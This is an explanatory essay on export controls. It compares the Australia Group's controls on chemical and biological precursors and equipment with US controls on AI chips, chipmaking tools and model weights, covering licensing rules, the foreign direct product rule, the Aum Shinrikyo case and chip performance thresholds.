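# Controlling equipment rather than knowledge: the record of chemical and biological export controls and what it predicts for AI chips

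## What export controls on equipment are and how the two regimes arose

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information to another country. Governments have long applied such laws to arms, and they also apply them to dual-use goods, which have both civilian uses and weapons or military uses. For some dangerous technologies, the controls on dual-use goods matter most, because the science is already in textbooks and journals and no law can make it secret again. A government can still withhold enabling equipment, meaning the machines and materials needed to build the capability at a useful scale.

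Two sets of rules follow this strategy. The older one covers chemicals, microbes and equipment that could be used in a chemical or biological weapons programme. The Australia Group, an informal group of states, has coordinated it since 1985. The newer one covers the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence and the machines that make those processors. The United States introduced it in October 2022, with China as the main target. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, administers it.

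### The goods

Most of the older items are everyday industrial products. Precursors are chemicals that a state can turn into chemical weapons, and many are also widely used to make pesticides, plastics, dyes and medicines. Reaction vessels are tanks in which chemical plants mix substances and let them react. The ones that need a licence have corrosion-resistant walls or linings, which drug makers and weapons plants both need because some of their ingredients attack ordinary steel. Fermenters are closed tanks that keep microbes warm, fed and mixed while they multiply. Makers of vaccines, antibiotics and enzymes depend on them, and a state with a biological weapons programme could grow pathogens in the same tanks.

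An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models in data centres. The best known is the H100 from the American company Nvidia, and developers link such chips by the thousand. Nvidia designs its chips but leaves the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and the most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Foundries need fabrication tools, the machines that lay down, etch and inspect thin layers of material on a disc of silicon. The hardest of these to build are lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced ones. These goods have even broader civilian uses than a fermenter, and the same chip can run a shopping assistant, a search for new drugs or a military planning system.

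### From the list to the licence

Export controls on equipment start with a control list, which is a published list of items that need an export licence. The list defines each item by technical parameters, such as a reaction vessel's capacity and the material of the surfaces that touch the chemicals. For an AI chip, the parameters are mainly measures of computing speed. Most tanks and chips do not need a licence, and an exporter can check whether a product does by comparing its data sheet with the list.

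To export a listed item, a company applies to its own government, stating what it wants to sell, to whom and for what purpose. The application usually includes an end-use certificate, the buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. The certificate is only a promise, so officials have to judge the people behind it. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), they consider whether any party to the deal has a record of clandestine purchasing, whether the stated use makes sense, what part brokers and distributors play, whether the buyer has diverted earlier deliveries, and how good the receiving country's export controls are. Before approving the sale, the exporting government should satisfy itself that the buyer will not re-export the goods or that the receiving government would control them in the same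 way. Otherwise, it should obtain an assurance that nobody will pass them to a third country without its consent.

The government refuses the licence if it judges that the buyer intends the goods for a chemical or biological weapons programme or for terrorism, or that "a significant risk of diversion exists". The second ground matters in practice because officials can use it without proving a weapons purpose. Otherwise the sale goes ahead. The Australia Group's *Background Paper*, from around 2000, stresses that licensing is not an automatic ban and that governments refuse only where they have a particular concern about diversion. Licensing is of some use to the authorities even when they approve the sale. *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), from Romania's National Agency for Export Controls, notes that licensing makes the trade in sensitive goods visible and provides the legal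 authority to stop a sale.

No list can cover everything a weapons programme might buy, so governments add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or is told that they are meant for a prohibited use. Under the Australia Group's version, an exporter needs a licence if officials say that unlisted goods may be intended for chemical or biological weapons activities. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must notify the officials, who then decide whether to require a licence. The control works well when an intelligence service has identified the buyer, but hardly at all when neither the seller nor the government suspects anything.

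Two further clauses prevent exporters from avoiding the list by selling equipment as part of a larger package. The first controls an otherwise uncontrolled machine if a controlled component is its principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove that component. The second controls the sale of a complete plant for making a weapons agent or a listed precursor, whatever the plant's size.

Penalties come from national law, since the Australia Group has no power to punish anyone. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to control exports of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to back those controls with criminal or civil penalties. In the United States a wilful violation of the export rules can bring up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to one million dollars. BIS can also bar a company from dealing in American exports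 altogether, which may be worse for a trading firm.

### The Australia Group

The older regime grew out of the Iran-Iraq War. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984), Iran first told the UN on 3 November 1983 that Iraq was using chemical weapons against it. The Secretary-General sent a team of specialists to Iran, and their report went to the Security Council in March 1984. A fact sheet by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (1984), recorded that the team had conclusively verified one of the attacks. The Australia Group's *History* says the UN investigation also found that Iraq had bought at least some of its precursors and materials through legitimate trade. In May 1984, however, SIPRI was still unsure whether the weapons came from domestic or foreign sources. Later evidence of Iraq's purchases removed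 that doubt.

In April 1984, several governments began to require licences to export certain chemicals, but each had its own list and procedure. Buyers soon tried to exploit the differences. Australia therefore proposed in April 1985 that the countries with such controls meet to align them, and fifteen countries and the European Commission did so in Brussels that June. The meetings continued, and there is now an annual plenary, usually in Paris, with Australia as permanent chair.

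The scope widened in steps. NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates the first common "warning list" of 50 dual-use chemicals to 1989. In 1991 the members agreed to control all 50 for every destination, and in the same year they took up manufacturing equipment, biological agents and biological equipment. They had two shocks behind them by then, the exposure of Western firms that had helped to build a chemical weapons plant in Libya and growing evidence that biological weapons programmes were drawing on civilian supplies. The chemical list reached 63 entries by 2005, and NTI puts it at over 89 today. The Australia Group now publishes five common control lists:

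- chemical weapons precursors;
- dual-use chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment, with related technology and software;
- dual-use biological equipment, with related technology and software;
- human and animal pathogens and toxins;
- plant pathogens.

The equipment lists thus cover some know-how as well as machines, but not know-how already in the public domain. Members also tend to update the lists after events. For example, they added the precursors of the Novichok nerve agents in February 2020, about two years after attackers used one of these agents in Salisbury, England.

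The Australia Group grew from its original 15 states to 42, plus the European Union. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) shows that this growth was uneven. Nine states joined between 1991 and 1995, several of them former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. South Korea became the thirtieth member in 1996, and most later members joined as the EU expanded. Since 2007, only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined. An applicant must make, export or tranship the controlled goods, belong to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, run its own effective licensing system, and have the agreement of every existing member. China and Russia are not members.

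Countries that do not join the Australia Group can still declare that they follow its guidelines and lists. Kazakhstan was the first to do so, in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro were the next, in 2025 (Australia Group, 2026). Many more states copy the lists into national law without making a declaration, so the Group influences trade beyond its membership.

The Australia Group makes all decisions by consensus, so one objection can block a new entry. Licensing officials settle most list changes in a subsidiary body, the Implementation Meeting, while enforcement officers and technical experts meet separately. Between meetings, the Group sometimes uses a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Consensus slows decisions, and Brockmann notes the frequent complaint that such regimes are late to control new technologies. He also finds that the Australia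 Group has agreed on list changes more consistently than the other three multilateral export control regimes, which cover missiles, nuclear goods, and conventional arms with related dual-use goods. Russia belongs to all three, and its 2022 invasion of Ukraine has hampered their work.

A shared control list would achieve little if a buyer refused by one member could simply order from a competitor in another, so members also follow a "no undercut" policy. If France refuses a licence to export a fermenter to a laboratory, and the laboratory then orders a similar machine from a German firm, Germany must consult France before granting a licence. The duty applies when the second export is "essentially identical" to the one refused, which for equipment means the same or similar specifications and the same consignee. It lapses once the first refusal has expired or France has withdrawn it. After consulting,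 Germany may still approve the export, because each member keeps the final decision on its own exports. The policy does not cover refusals under catch-all controls, so if one member blocks an unlisted item, another may sell the same item without consulting it.

Members' commitments to the Group are political and not legally binding, so ignoring its guidelines would not in itself break a treaty.

### The treaties that ban the weapons

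The Australia Group regulates trade but does not prohibit any weapons. Treaties do that, and they bind the states that join them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but left states free to make and keep them. Iran had been a party since 1929 and Iraq since 1931, so Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran broke a treaty, but its purchases of chemicals and factory equipment generally did not.

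The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, went further. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and Article III forbids them to help anyone else do so. It has no inspectorate, and its members are still discussing how to verify compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and a permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspects declared sites. The convention also restricts trade in the chemicals listed in its schedules. These schedules overlap with the Australia Group's precursor list but are not identical to it, and they do not cover reaction vessels or other equipment.

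For its first twelve years, the Australia Group controlled the ingredients of a weapon that no treaty in force forbade states to possess. Members now describe licensing as a way to carry out their treaty duties, because a state that must not assist a weapons programme needs a way to know what its companies ship. Many developing countries object. Both conventions also promise cooperation and trade for peaceful purposes, and critics argue that a self-selected group of suppliers should not decide who may buy civilian equipment. China has raised this complaint formally by tabling three resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in the UN General Assembly. The Group's answer, set out in the Romanian booklet in 2005, is that licensing has a minimal effect on total trade and affects only sales to a small number of countries with an apparent interest in such weapons. Participants in the regime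 wrote that defence, so it carries limited weight as evidence, but it does describe the intended design, in which the controls are narrow and a commercial buyer should normally get its fermenter.

### American controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools

No treaty bans AI chips or the models that run on them. The US government imposed the newer controls because it judged that advanced computing would strengthen China's military and that American companies had the means to limit it.

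On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for sales to China of chips above set performance levels, goods for supercomputers, and fabrication tools for advanced chips. Earlier American measures had mostly targeted particular companies or military users. The new ones applied to the whole country, covering ordinary internet firms as well as arms laboratories. Japan and the Netherlands, the other main makers of fabrication tools, introduced their own controls on advanced tools during 2023.

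On 17 October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds, because Nvidia had begun to sell China modified chips that fell just below the old ones, and extended the chip controls to more than forty other countries through which chips might reach China. On 2 December 2024 it added to the controls high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and two dozen further types of fabrication tool. It also placed 140 more companies, most of them Chinese, on the Entity List, its register of firms that need a licence for American goods.

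The most ambitious step was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have sorted countries into tiers. Close allies would have been able to buy AI chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and arms-embargoed countries such as China would have remained shut out. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. American chip companies and several partner governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

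The US government issued no full replacement for eighteen months, and in that time it changed its position more than once on whether Nvidia could sell China its H20 and H200 chips. On 19 November 2026, an interim rule took effect that tightened the controls again, chiefly by covering chips in data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop buyers from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the sequence as a steady expansion "albeit in fits and starts". The dates fit that description, and they also show that chip exporters have rarely had two years under the same rules.

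### How American law reaches a Taiwanese factory

A finished AI chip may never enter the United States. TSMC can make it in Taiwan, another firm can mount it in a server elsewhere in Asia, and a third can deliver it. Under ordinary principles of jurisdiction, Taiwan would decide whether the chip may leave, and the United States would have no say.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of specified American software or technology, or if the factory that made it relies on major equipment that is itself such a product. In 2020 BIS used the rule to stop foreign foundries from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and in October 2022 it wrote a version for AI chips and supercomputers. Leading foundries all use American design software and tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly every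 advanced chip in the world. The Diffusion Rule widened the AI chip version to cover shipments to any destination, and as Morrison Foerster points out, BIS kept that worldwide scope when it repealed most of the Diffusion Rule's other provisions.

The foreign direct product rule is a different solution to the problem the Australia Group faced in 1985. Each member of the Group licenses exports from its own territory, and the members coordinate by comparing control lists and consulting one another about licence refusals. The rule lets a single government require its own licence for another country's exports without having to persuade 42 states. It works only if the foreign manufacturer complies, which it does mainly because it cannot run its factory without American suppliers. The arrangement will therefore last only as long as the manufacturer depends on those suppliers.

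In the Background Paper, the Australia Group's members wrote that licensing had "clearly raised the cost" of acquiring chemical weapons by drying up some sources of supply, but they accepted that controls on goods alone could not be "a complete barrier" in the longer term. Most supplier states shared those controls, which were directed at a few weapons programmes. The chip controls are four years old, depend mainly on one government, and aim to hold back the computing power of the world's second-largest economy, including for civilian uses. These differences raise the question of whether the older record can tell us how the newer controls will fare.

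## Equipment and knowledge: the case for controlling things

The Australia Group and the American chip rules both rest on the view that governments can control machines more easily than ideas. That is plainly true when comparing a steel tank with a page in a textbook. The cases in between are harder, partly because people use "knowledge" to mean four things that spread in different ways, and export law can control some of them far better than others.

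### Four things called knowledge

Published science is what anyone can read in journals, textbooks and patents. Technical documents are the drawings, manuals, specifications and source code that a company keeps private or gives only to customers. They are as easy to copy as a journal article, but their owner can refuse to share them.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. An experienced technician may notice that a laboratory culture is going wrong well before she can say how she knows, and newcomers mostly learn this kind of skill by working beside someone who has it. Direct help from experts tends to bring other forms of knowledge with it. An engineer who spends three months starting up a foreign plant will also explain the literature, bring the manuals and train the staff. Officials can identify the engineer by name, employer and passport, so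 they can question or refuse that person.

A company that buys a good fermenter benefits from decades of its maker's engineering without having to understand it, and a laboratory can use an H100 without knowing how to design one. Withholding equipment can therefore hurt a programme even if its scientists know the published research, because they must either learn to make the equipment themselves or do without it.

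### The argument and its premises

CyberScoop's 2023 news article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* sets out the argument for AI. An advanced AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power, which the researcher Ben Buchanan called the "AI triad". Governments can hardly control data or algorithms, but only a handful of companies make the necessary processors, and Nvidia dominates the high end of that market. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, conceded that hardware was not an ideal way to govern AI but called it "the best one we have available".

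The case for controlling reaction vessels and fermenters has the same shape. It rests on four premises:

1. Officials can count machines and materials and stop them at a border.
2. A machine that one party is using is not available to anyone else.
3. Few companies make the equipment, so a small group of governments can withhold it.
4. Nobody can recall knowledge after its publication.

The argument also needs a fifth premise, which its supporters often leave unsaid: lack of equipment must be what actually holds the programme back.

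Counting works well for large manufactured goods. A fermenter has a maker, a serial number and a customs declaration, and so does a server full of AI chips. Precursors are harder to follow, since officials can weigh a shipment at the border but nothing identifies the chemical after the buyer opens the drum. Export controls also work only when something has to cross a border. A buyer inside a supplier country is not subject to them, and a customer who rents chips in a foreign data centre can use them without the machines moving.

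The strongest reason to control equipment is probably that equipment, unlike information, is what economists call a "rival" good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves less for others. If one controlled fermenter in ten reaches a barred user, that user has only one fermenter, but if one copy in ten of a secret document leaks, everyone who wants the document can have it. An imperfect control on equipment can therefore still reduce what a programme has to work with, while an equally imperfect control on information may achieve nothing.

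However, the products of rival equipment may not be rival themselves. A chemical agent is rival, like the vessel that made it, so a programme that needs more has to make more. Microbes multiply, so a small sample can supply many laboratories, which is one reason the Australia Group lists pathogens as well as fermenters. A trained AI model, the most valuable thing people make with chips, is the extreme case. Producing it may take thousands of chips and months of work, but copying it afterward costs almost nothing.

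The premise that there are few suppliers fits AI much better than chemistry. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each dominate their markets in a way that no maker of corrosion-resistant tanks ever has. Brockmann counts the spread of the chemical and biotechnology industries among the Australia Group's structural problems, and notes that members must consider whether a product is available elsewhere before agreeing to list it. The Group needed 42 states to cover its market, while for AI chips the United States needed only Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.

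Published knowledge cannot be recalled, but much of what a weapons programme needs has never been published, and the people who hold it can still decide what to do with it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, faced that decision when he led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) deliberately blurred some technical details in *Aum Shinrikyo* and kept the appendix on the cult's production method out of general circulation. They evidently thought that some of this information was not already in the open literature.

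### Controls on know-how

The older regime has always applied to knowledge as well as objects. Its stated aim covers "tangible and intangible transfers", and an intangible transfer can be an email, a download, a telephone call or a training session. The Australia Group's lists define "technology" as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. This information can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as instruction, training and consulting. On paper, licensing therefore covers private documents and expert help, and even tacit skill when one person teaches it to another.

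A German firm with a licence to sell a listed fermenter to a vaccine maker abroad may also send the minimum information the buyer needs to install, run and repair the machine. The firm needs a further licence to email the production drawings or to send an engineer to teach the buyer how to build such fermenters. American law goes further. Under its "deemed export" rule, an American company that shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in Ohio is treated as having exported it to that employee's home country.

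Software gets similar treatment, except that the law has mostly not controlled its remote use. BIS has long regarded making controlled software available for download abroad as an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But a company that lets foreigners run the same software on an American server has generally exported nothing, as long as they cannot download it and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

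These controls do not require a licence for information in the public domain, meaning information made available without restrictions on its further circulation. They also exempt basic scientific research, which the lists describe as work undertaken mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. A smaller exemption covers the minimum information needed for a patent application. These exemptions make sense because requiring licences for information that everybody can already read would burden honest researchers without stopping anyone else.

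The boundary is hard to draw in practice. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, that he needed an export licence before sending a paper on bird flu to an American journal. Fouchier thought his work was basic research, and it was about to enter the public domain anyway. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed it, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had.

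Controls on knowledge are even harder to enforce. Customs officers do not open emails, and a sender who shares a file keeps the original, so no missing stock or undelivered shipment reveals the transfer. Officials usually learn of a violation through an audit or an informer, long after the recipient has read the document. Control lists also suit know-how poorly, because it has no physical specifications such as a vessel's volume or wall material. Compliance depends heavily on senders recognising that they are exporters, which a machine-tool company generally does and a university department may not.

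Brockmann finds that governments now worry more about sensitive know-how that passes through international scientific cooperation, while the Australia Group's membership criteria still emphasise manufacturers. He wants the Group to explain the limits of list-based controls and make more use of outreach to researchers and controls that do not rely on a list. These proposals are sensible, but such outreach and controls both depend on somebody noticing a suspicious recipient.

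The contrast between controlling equipment and controlling knowledge is partly one of emphasis. Governments emphasize equipment because they can check it, while controls on know-how mainly restrain people who are willing to obey them.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the missing skill

A more serious objection is that a programme may fail for reasons that have little to do with equipment, in which case denying it equipment achieves nothing. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, which began as a yoga school in the 1980s and came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world.

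Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its senior members included a physician, a chemist and a researcher who had done doctoral work on viruses. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried repeatedly to spread biological agents, but no one is known to have fallen ill. Its chemical attacks killed people in Matsumoto in 1994 and in Tokyo in 1995, where 13 people died and some 6,000 needed hospital treatment.

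Danzig's team interviewed former members of the cult, some of them on death row, to find out why its two programmes had gone so differently. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project and so is not a fully independent witness, thinks that the cult most probably never had a dangerous microbe, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it anyway. The cult had premises, money and large home-made tanks, but its chief biologist was a virologist who had little practice with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of the first edition (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). In chemistry, by contrast, he thought that a properly trained person could "follow the recipe".

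The cult's organisation made its shortage of skill worse. A small inner circle did most of the weapons work, which protected the secret but, as Danzig and colleagues point out, also shut out people whose skills might have helped. Money and authority went to leaders who could not judge the science, and some of them exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. Even weak police pressure disrupted the work. In 1990, after officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

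Two books on biological weapons imply more broadly that an analyst who counts a country's fermenters and reads its journals will tend to overestimate what it can do. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the large Soviet and American programmes with smaller ones, including Aum's, and concludes that results depended heavily on whether managers kept experienced teams together and let them share what they knew. Even inside the Soviet Union, moving work from one site to another took experienced staff as well as written procedures. Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticises American threat assessments for assuming that biological weapons would spread along with biotechnology. Vogel studied how scientists carry out published experiments and found that methods which look like recipes on paper rely on skills that particular laboratories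 have built up over years.

This evidence is a good reason to doubt that equipment is always the bottleneck, but equipment still matters because a programme can need both equipment and skill. The scarcer of the two then limits the result, and more of the other changes little. Aum's biologists were short of skill, so a stricter control on fermenters would probably have made little difference to them. A government that already employs trained people, as Iraq did after sending scientists abroad to study, is limited by equipment instead. Refusing a licence can therefore hinder a government like Iraq's even if the same refusal would do little to stop a group like Aum.

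People acquire tacit knowledge by running machines, so a programme that cannot get the machines also loses the chance to learn by using them. But skilled engineers can eventually build what they cannot buy. China produced an atomic bomb, a thermonuclear bomb and a satellite despite export controls, and the political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that such history made him sceptical of "grand visions for what export restrictions can do."

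Aum is an odd test of export controls because it did much of its work inside Japan, a founding member of the Australia Group, and a purchase from a domestic supplier needs no export licence. The only front company in the study's account of these early years bought land. The cult found suitable equipment and materials for its chemical programme readily available on the open market, and Danzig and colleagues think this helped it succeed. With adequate skill and the goods on sale, the cult killed people, which supports the case for controlling the goods.

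In their second edition, Danzig and colleagues corrected an earlier finding and concluded that the cult had made considerable amounts of sarin in the laboratory but had never got its purpose-built factory into production. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor in the inner circle, told them that a few more years would have been enough. Enabling equipment should matter most in factory production, but one failed factory is not enough evidence to separate problems with the machinery from problems with the people running it.

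The cult also avoided buying its microbes from a legitimate culture collection. Bleek presumes it feared that investigators would trace the order. Danzig and colleagues attribute the choice to a more general wish for self-sufficiency and a belief that making things in-house would be quicker and cheaper. If Bleek is right, fear of leaving a sales record led the cult to use a worse source, without any official having to refuse an order.

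### Methods, engineers and model weights

The basic methods of AI are public. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, appeared in a freely available paper in 2017, and no export control could now withdraw it. The leading companies have since become more secretive, and much of what they know about preparing data and keeping a training run going across thousands of chips is in private documents or their engineers' heads. Better methods can reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so leaks of this knowledge can directly weaken chip controls.

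Engineers who change employers take their know-how with them, even though they may have to leave their files behind. Contracts and trade-secret law usually constrain them more than export law does. Chipmaking is a partial exception, because BIS's October 2022 rules controlled expert help as well as machines. They required American citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. This requirement did not apply to everyone with the relevant skill. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, had already become co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry, in 2017.

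BIS has no comparable rule for people who develop AI models, and one might not achieve much. China trains many AI researchers and has companies where they can gain experience, so the shortage of skill that held back Aum's biologists is unlikely to hold China back much. If skill is plentiful and advanced chips are scarce, it makes more sense to control the chips. The tacit-knowledge argument therefore supports chip controls against China, although it weakens the case for fermenter controls against a small group.

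Model weights are harder to classify as equipment or knowledge. Their holder can use the model without learning how its developers built it, as the owner of a machine can, but can also copy the weights like any document. Once a developer publishes the weights of an "open-weight" model, anyone can download and keep them, and a single theft of private weights has much the same effect. "All it takes is one person to leak the model," Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told CyberScoop. Running the model still takes chips, so a chip control can limit how many copies a recipient operates and how fast, but it cannot recover the model.

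The United States did try to control model weights. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule added ECCN 4E091 to the American control list. An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, tells exporters which licence rules apply to an item. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covers closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. BIS left out open-weight models, consistent with the usual treatment of published information.

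BIS backed the entry with a foreign direct product rule for weights, so that some models trained abroad would need an American licence. It also warned American cloud providers to look closely at any US subsidiary of a foreign company that wanted an advanced model trained for it and the weights handed over. In such a case, officials would have had an identifiable company to hold responsible, which would have been much harder if someone had stolen the weights.

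BIS never enforced the entry. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's client note *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The entry stayed in the regulations until the interim rule of November 2026 removed it. BIS did not mention weights in its press release on that rule.

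The control on weights therefore has no enforcement record to judge it by. Its removal left American policy relying more heavily on hardware controls, while the debate over open weights moved to Congress. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs for companies across the economy (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

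## What makes an item worth controlling, and where to set the threshold

To write a control list, governments must choose goods that a weapons programme or an AI developer would be hurt by losing, then decide how large, fast or well sealed a product must be before its exporter needs permission. Manufacturers can design products to fall just below these limits, as Nvidia has done twice with its chips since 2022.

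### Four tests of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a necessary input with so few suppliers that a small group of governments can withhold it. An item comes close to that description if it passes four tests:

- The capability cannot reach a useful scale without the item.
- Few companies make it, and their governments can agree to withhold it.
- A barred state would need many years to make its own.
- Officials can tell a dangerous use from an ordinary one.

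Five of the goods now under control score very differently.

| Item | Necessary? | Few suppliers? | Hard to copy? | Dangerous use easy to tell apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor chemicals | Strong. A chemical weapons programme cannot start without them. | Weak. Chemical firms in many countries sell them. | Weak. A state with a good chemical industry can make many of them. | Weak. Makers of pesticides and plastics order the same chemicals. |
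| Corrosion-resistant reaction vessels | Middling. They matter for factory output, much less for a laboratory batch. | Weak. Engineering firms on several continents build them. | Middling. A copier needs special alloys or linings and skilled metalworkers. | Weak. Drug makers buy the same vessels. |
| Fermenters | Middling. They matter for quantity, but microbes multiply from a small sample. | Weak. The biotechnology industry has spread widely. | Middling. A plain tank is easy to build, and good seals and controls are harder. | Weak. Vaccine and enzyme makers use the same tanks. |
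| AI chips | Strong. Training a leading model takes thousands of them. | Strong. Nvidia designs most of the best ones and TSMC makes them. | Middling. Chinese firms make their own, but slower ones. | Weak. One chip can serve a shop or an army. |
| The most advanced lithography machines | Strong. Foundries need them to print the best chips efficiently. | Very strong. Only ASML sells them. | Strong. ASML and its suppliers took decades to develop them. | Weak. They print chips for phones as well as for weapons. |

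The lithography machine comes nearest to a true chokepoint, while precursors pass only the first test.

Whether a programme needs a particular piece of equipment depends on the programme's scale. Aum Shinrikyo could make sarin in a laboratory without a factory, and a university can train a small language model on a handful of chips. Withholding equipment is therefore more reliable for limiting how much a programme can do than for stopping it entirely, so a sensible control list covers equipment of the size a serious programme would want.

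The supplier test depends on keeping suppliers' governments willing to enforce the controls, as well as on the number of companies. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, points out that the Japanese, South Korean and Dutch companies on which the controls rely also do a great deal of business in China. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo feared that Beijing would retaliate and that Japanese firms would lose customers. Park wants Washington to acknowledge these uneven costs and offset them. The United States can use the foreign direct product rule to press a reluctant ally, but an ally under pressure has less reason to police its own exporters vigorously.

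None of the five items does well on the last test. Officials who license fermenters make up for this by judging the buyer, which is manageable when only a few countries and front companies are a concern. BIS could not do the same for every company in China, because the Chinese government can obtain computing power from an internet firm if it wants to. BIS instead based its controls on the properties of the chip, assuming that the fastest chips matter most to the uses it fears. The policy therefore depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

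### How lists describe tanks

In the older lists, vessels and fermenters are controlled by their features, chiefly size, material and containment. These features are clues to how a buyer will use the equipment, which nobody can observe at the time of sale. Size separates production from bench work. A corrosion-resistant lining is expensive, so a buyer who pays for one probably means to put something corrosive inside. Containment is the most revealing, because a maker of ordinary food cultures mainly wants to keep stray microbes out of the tank, while anyone growing a pathogen also has to keep the microbes in. An entry that requires several features at once catches less ordinary trade than one based on size alone.

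Control lists occasionally take account of an item's purpose as well. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers certain filtration equipment but excludes filters that the manufacturer says are designed for treating patients' blood, as in kidney dialysis. It controls sealed laboratory isolators whatever their intended use, except for units in which hospitals nurse or move infected patients.

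Several small machines can do the work of a large one, which weakens every size limit. The Group deals with this outside the list. Its experts propose that governments warn industry about fermenters below the limit, especially combined orders and designs that link tanks together. The warning creates no licence requirement, so it depends on a salesperson noticing something odd and reporting it.

### Total processing performance and performance density

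BIS could not describe a chip by its volume or its lining. The main measure in its rules is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of times, in trillions per second, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, the step AI software repeats most. Chip makers' data sheets usually count each of these steps as two operations, and the 2 in the formula makes the official figure match. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. A chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same result in either format, and a seller cannot make a chip look slower by quoting its speed in a different format. Where the results differ, the highest counts.

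Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for when many of the numbers are zero, but the rule doesn't count it.) The H20, which Nvidia made for China, performs about 296 trillion, and 296 × 8 gives 2,368. That is about 15% of the H100's TPP, so a hundred H20s count as about 15 H100-equivalents (H100e).

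A limit on TPP alone would have the same weakness as a limit on tank size. A company could split a fast processor into several smaller ones, each below the limit, and mount them side by side. In October 2023 BIS therefore added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. A small chip can have a high density even if its TPP is modest. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The H20 has the same area of silicon, but Nvidia left most of its computing power unavailable, so its density is only 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

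Under the October 2023 rules, a data-centre chip bound for China came under control if it met any of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

The H100 meets all three. The H20 misses the 2,400 mark by 32 points, a little over 1%, and its density of 2.9 is also below 3.2. Nvidia clearly designed it to stay under both limits.

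As a side effect, these limits caught the RTX 4090, a graphics card Nvidia sells to gamers, because its TPP is a little above 5,000. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers. The November 2026 rule on rented computing extends the measure from single chips to data centres, with a limit of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s.

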